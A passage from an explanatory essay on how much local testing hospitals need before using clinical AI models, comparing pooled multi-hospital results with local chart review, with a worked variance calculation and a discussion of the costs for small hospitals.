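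They also expect regulators to demand this kind of testing, citing the European Union's AI Act, so hospitals that prepare now would save money later. Preparing has become less urgent in Europe, however. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

A hospital could instead rely mainly on results from many hospitals and add a small local check. Some guidance tends to support this approach. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* rejects a universal minimum and proposes matching validation to how widely a model will be used and how its mistakes would affect patients. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence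 in Healthcare* also recommends evaluation in proportion to risk.

How much pooled results can replace depends on how much hospitals differ. Suppose a program's sensitivity averages p across many hospitals and varies between them with a standard deviation of σ. A new hospital of the same kind can then expect a sensitivity of about p, give or take σ. A local test on n patients with the condition has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). The pooled results and the local test are equally informative when these two uncertainties are equal, which gives

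n = p(1 − p) / σ²

For an average sensitivity of 90% and a condition that 5% of patients have, the pooled results are worth this much local reading:

| Standard deviation between hospitals | Equivalent number of local cases | Cost of finding them by reading charts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 225 | $150,000 |
| 5 points | 36 | $24,000 |
| 10 points | 9 | $6,000 |

The full asthma test has 139 cases. If the standard deviation between hospitals is only 2 points, the pooled results therefore estimate a hospital's sensitivity more precisely than that test would. If it is 10 points, the pooled results are of very little use. At 5 points, combining the pooled results with a local test of 700 charts, which contain about 35 cases, would reduce the local test's margin of error from 10 points to about 7.

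This calculation works only if the new hospital resembles those in the pool and if enough of them have run tests to show how much results vary. The performance of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model varied too much within one network for an average to be a good guide to any one hospital. The heart surgery program in Cleveland performed similarly across hospitals, but they were sister hospitals. Pooling also requires some hospitals to keep running their own tests.

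A small local check can still catch some faults cheaply. At the invented hospital B, with its misread template question and unreadable scanned letters, reading 30 flagged charts would cost about $1,000 and turn up about 15 false alarms, since 60 of the 123 flagged patients were healthy. That many false alarms would make the template problem hard to overlook. Reading 30 unflagged charts would cost the same, but only 37 of the 877 unflagged patients had asthma, so there is a 27% chance that the sample would include none of them.

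A few dozen charts may therefore be enough to test a program whose misses do little harm and that has done consistently well at hospitals with similar records, but they are not enough for one whose misses could kill. Youssef and colleagues have the better argument when the EHR already records the outcomes a risk model predicts, because the hospital can then repeat the test at little cost.

### Small hospitals

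Bielick and colleagues acknowledge that academic centres can afford local validation far more easily than small, remote hospitals or those that treat many poor patients. They want similar hospitals to pool their validation data, vendors to supply ready-made testing tools, and governments to pay for shared infrastructure. They add that a hospital could limit a model to common conditions on which others have tested it thoroughly. If none of this is available, they question whether the hospital should use the model. Youssef and colleagues don't discuss small hospitals' costs, but they say even a little local data can help, and a hospital without past data can use silent mode.

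Under the pooled approach, a small hospital would look for results from similar hospitals and read a few dozen of its own charts. This overlaps with the first proposal of Bielick and colleagues, since a network of similar hospitals is a source of pooled results. The disagreement is about a hospital that can't run an adequate test of its own and has no such network. Bielick and colleagues would have it consider going without the model. That protects patients from an untested tool, but they may also miss out on its benefits. In their example of a community hospital without specialist radiologists, Bielick and colleagues ask whether AI could provide same-day readings of scans that patients now wait for.

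A hospital that uses other hospitals' test results needs to compare their records with its own, as well as their size. A 50-bed hospital that shares its software, templates and coding department with a large health system can learn more from that system's tests than from those of another 50-bed hospital with different software. An independent hospital has no parent system to learn from, and it has fewer results from similar hospitals to pool because independent hospitals test their models less often.
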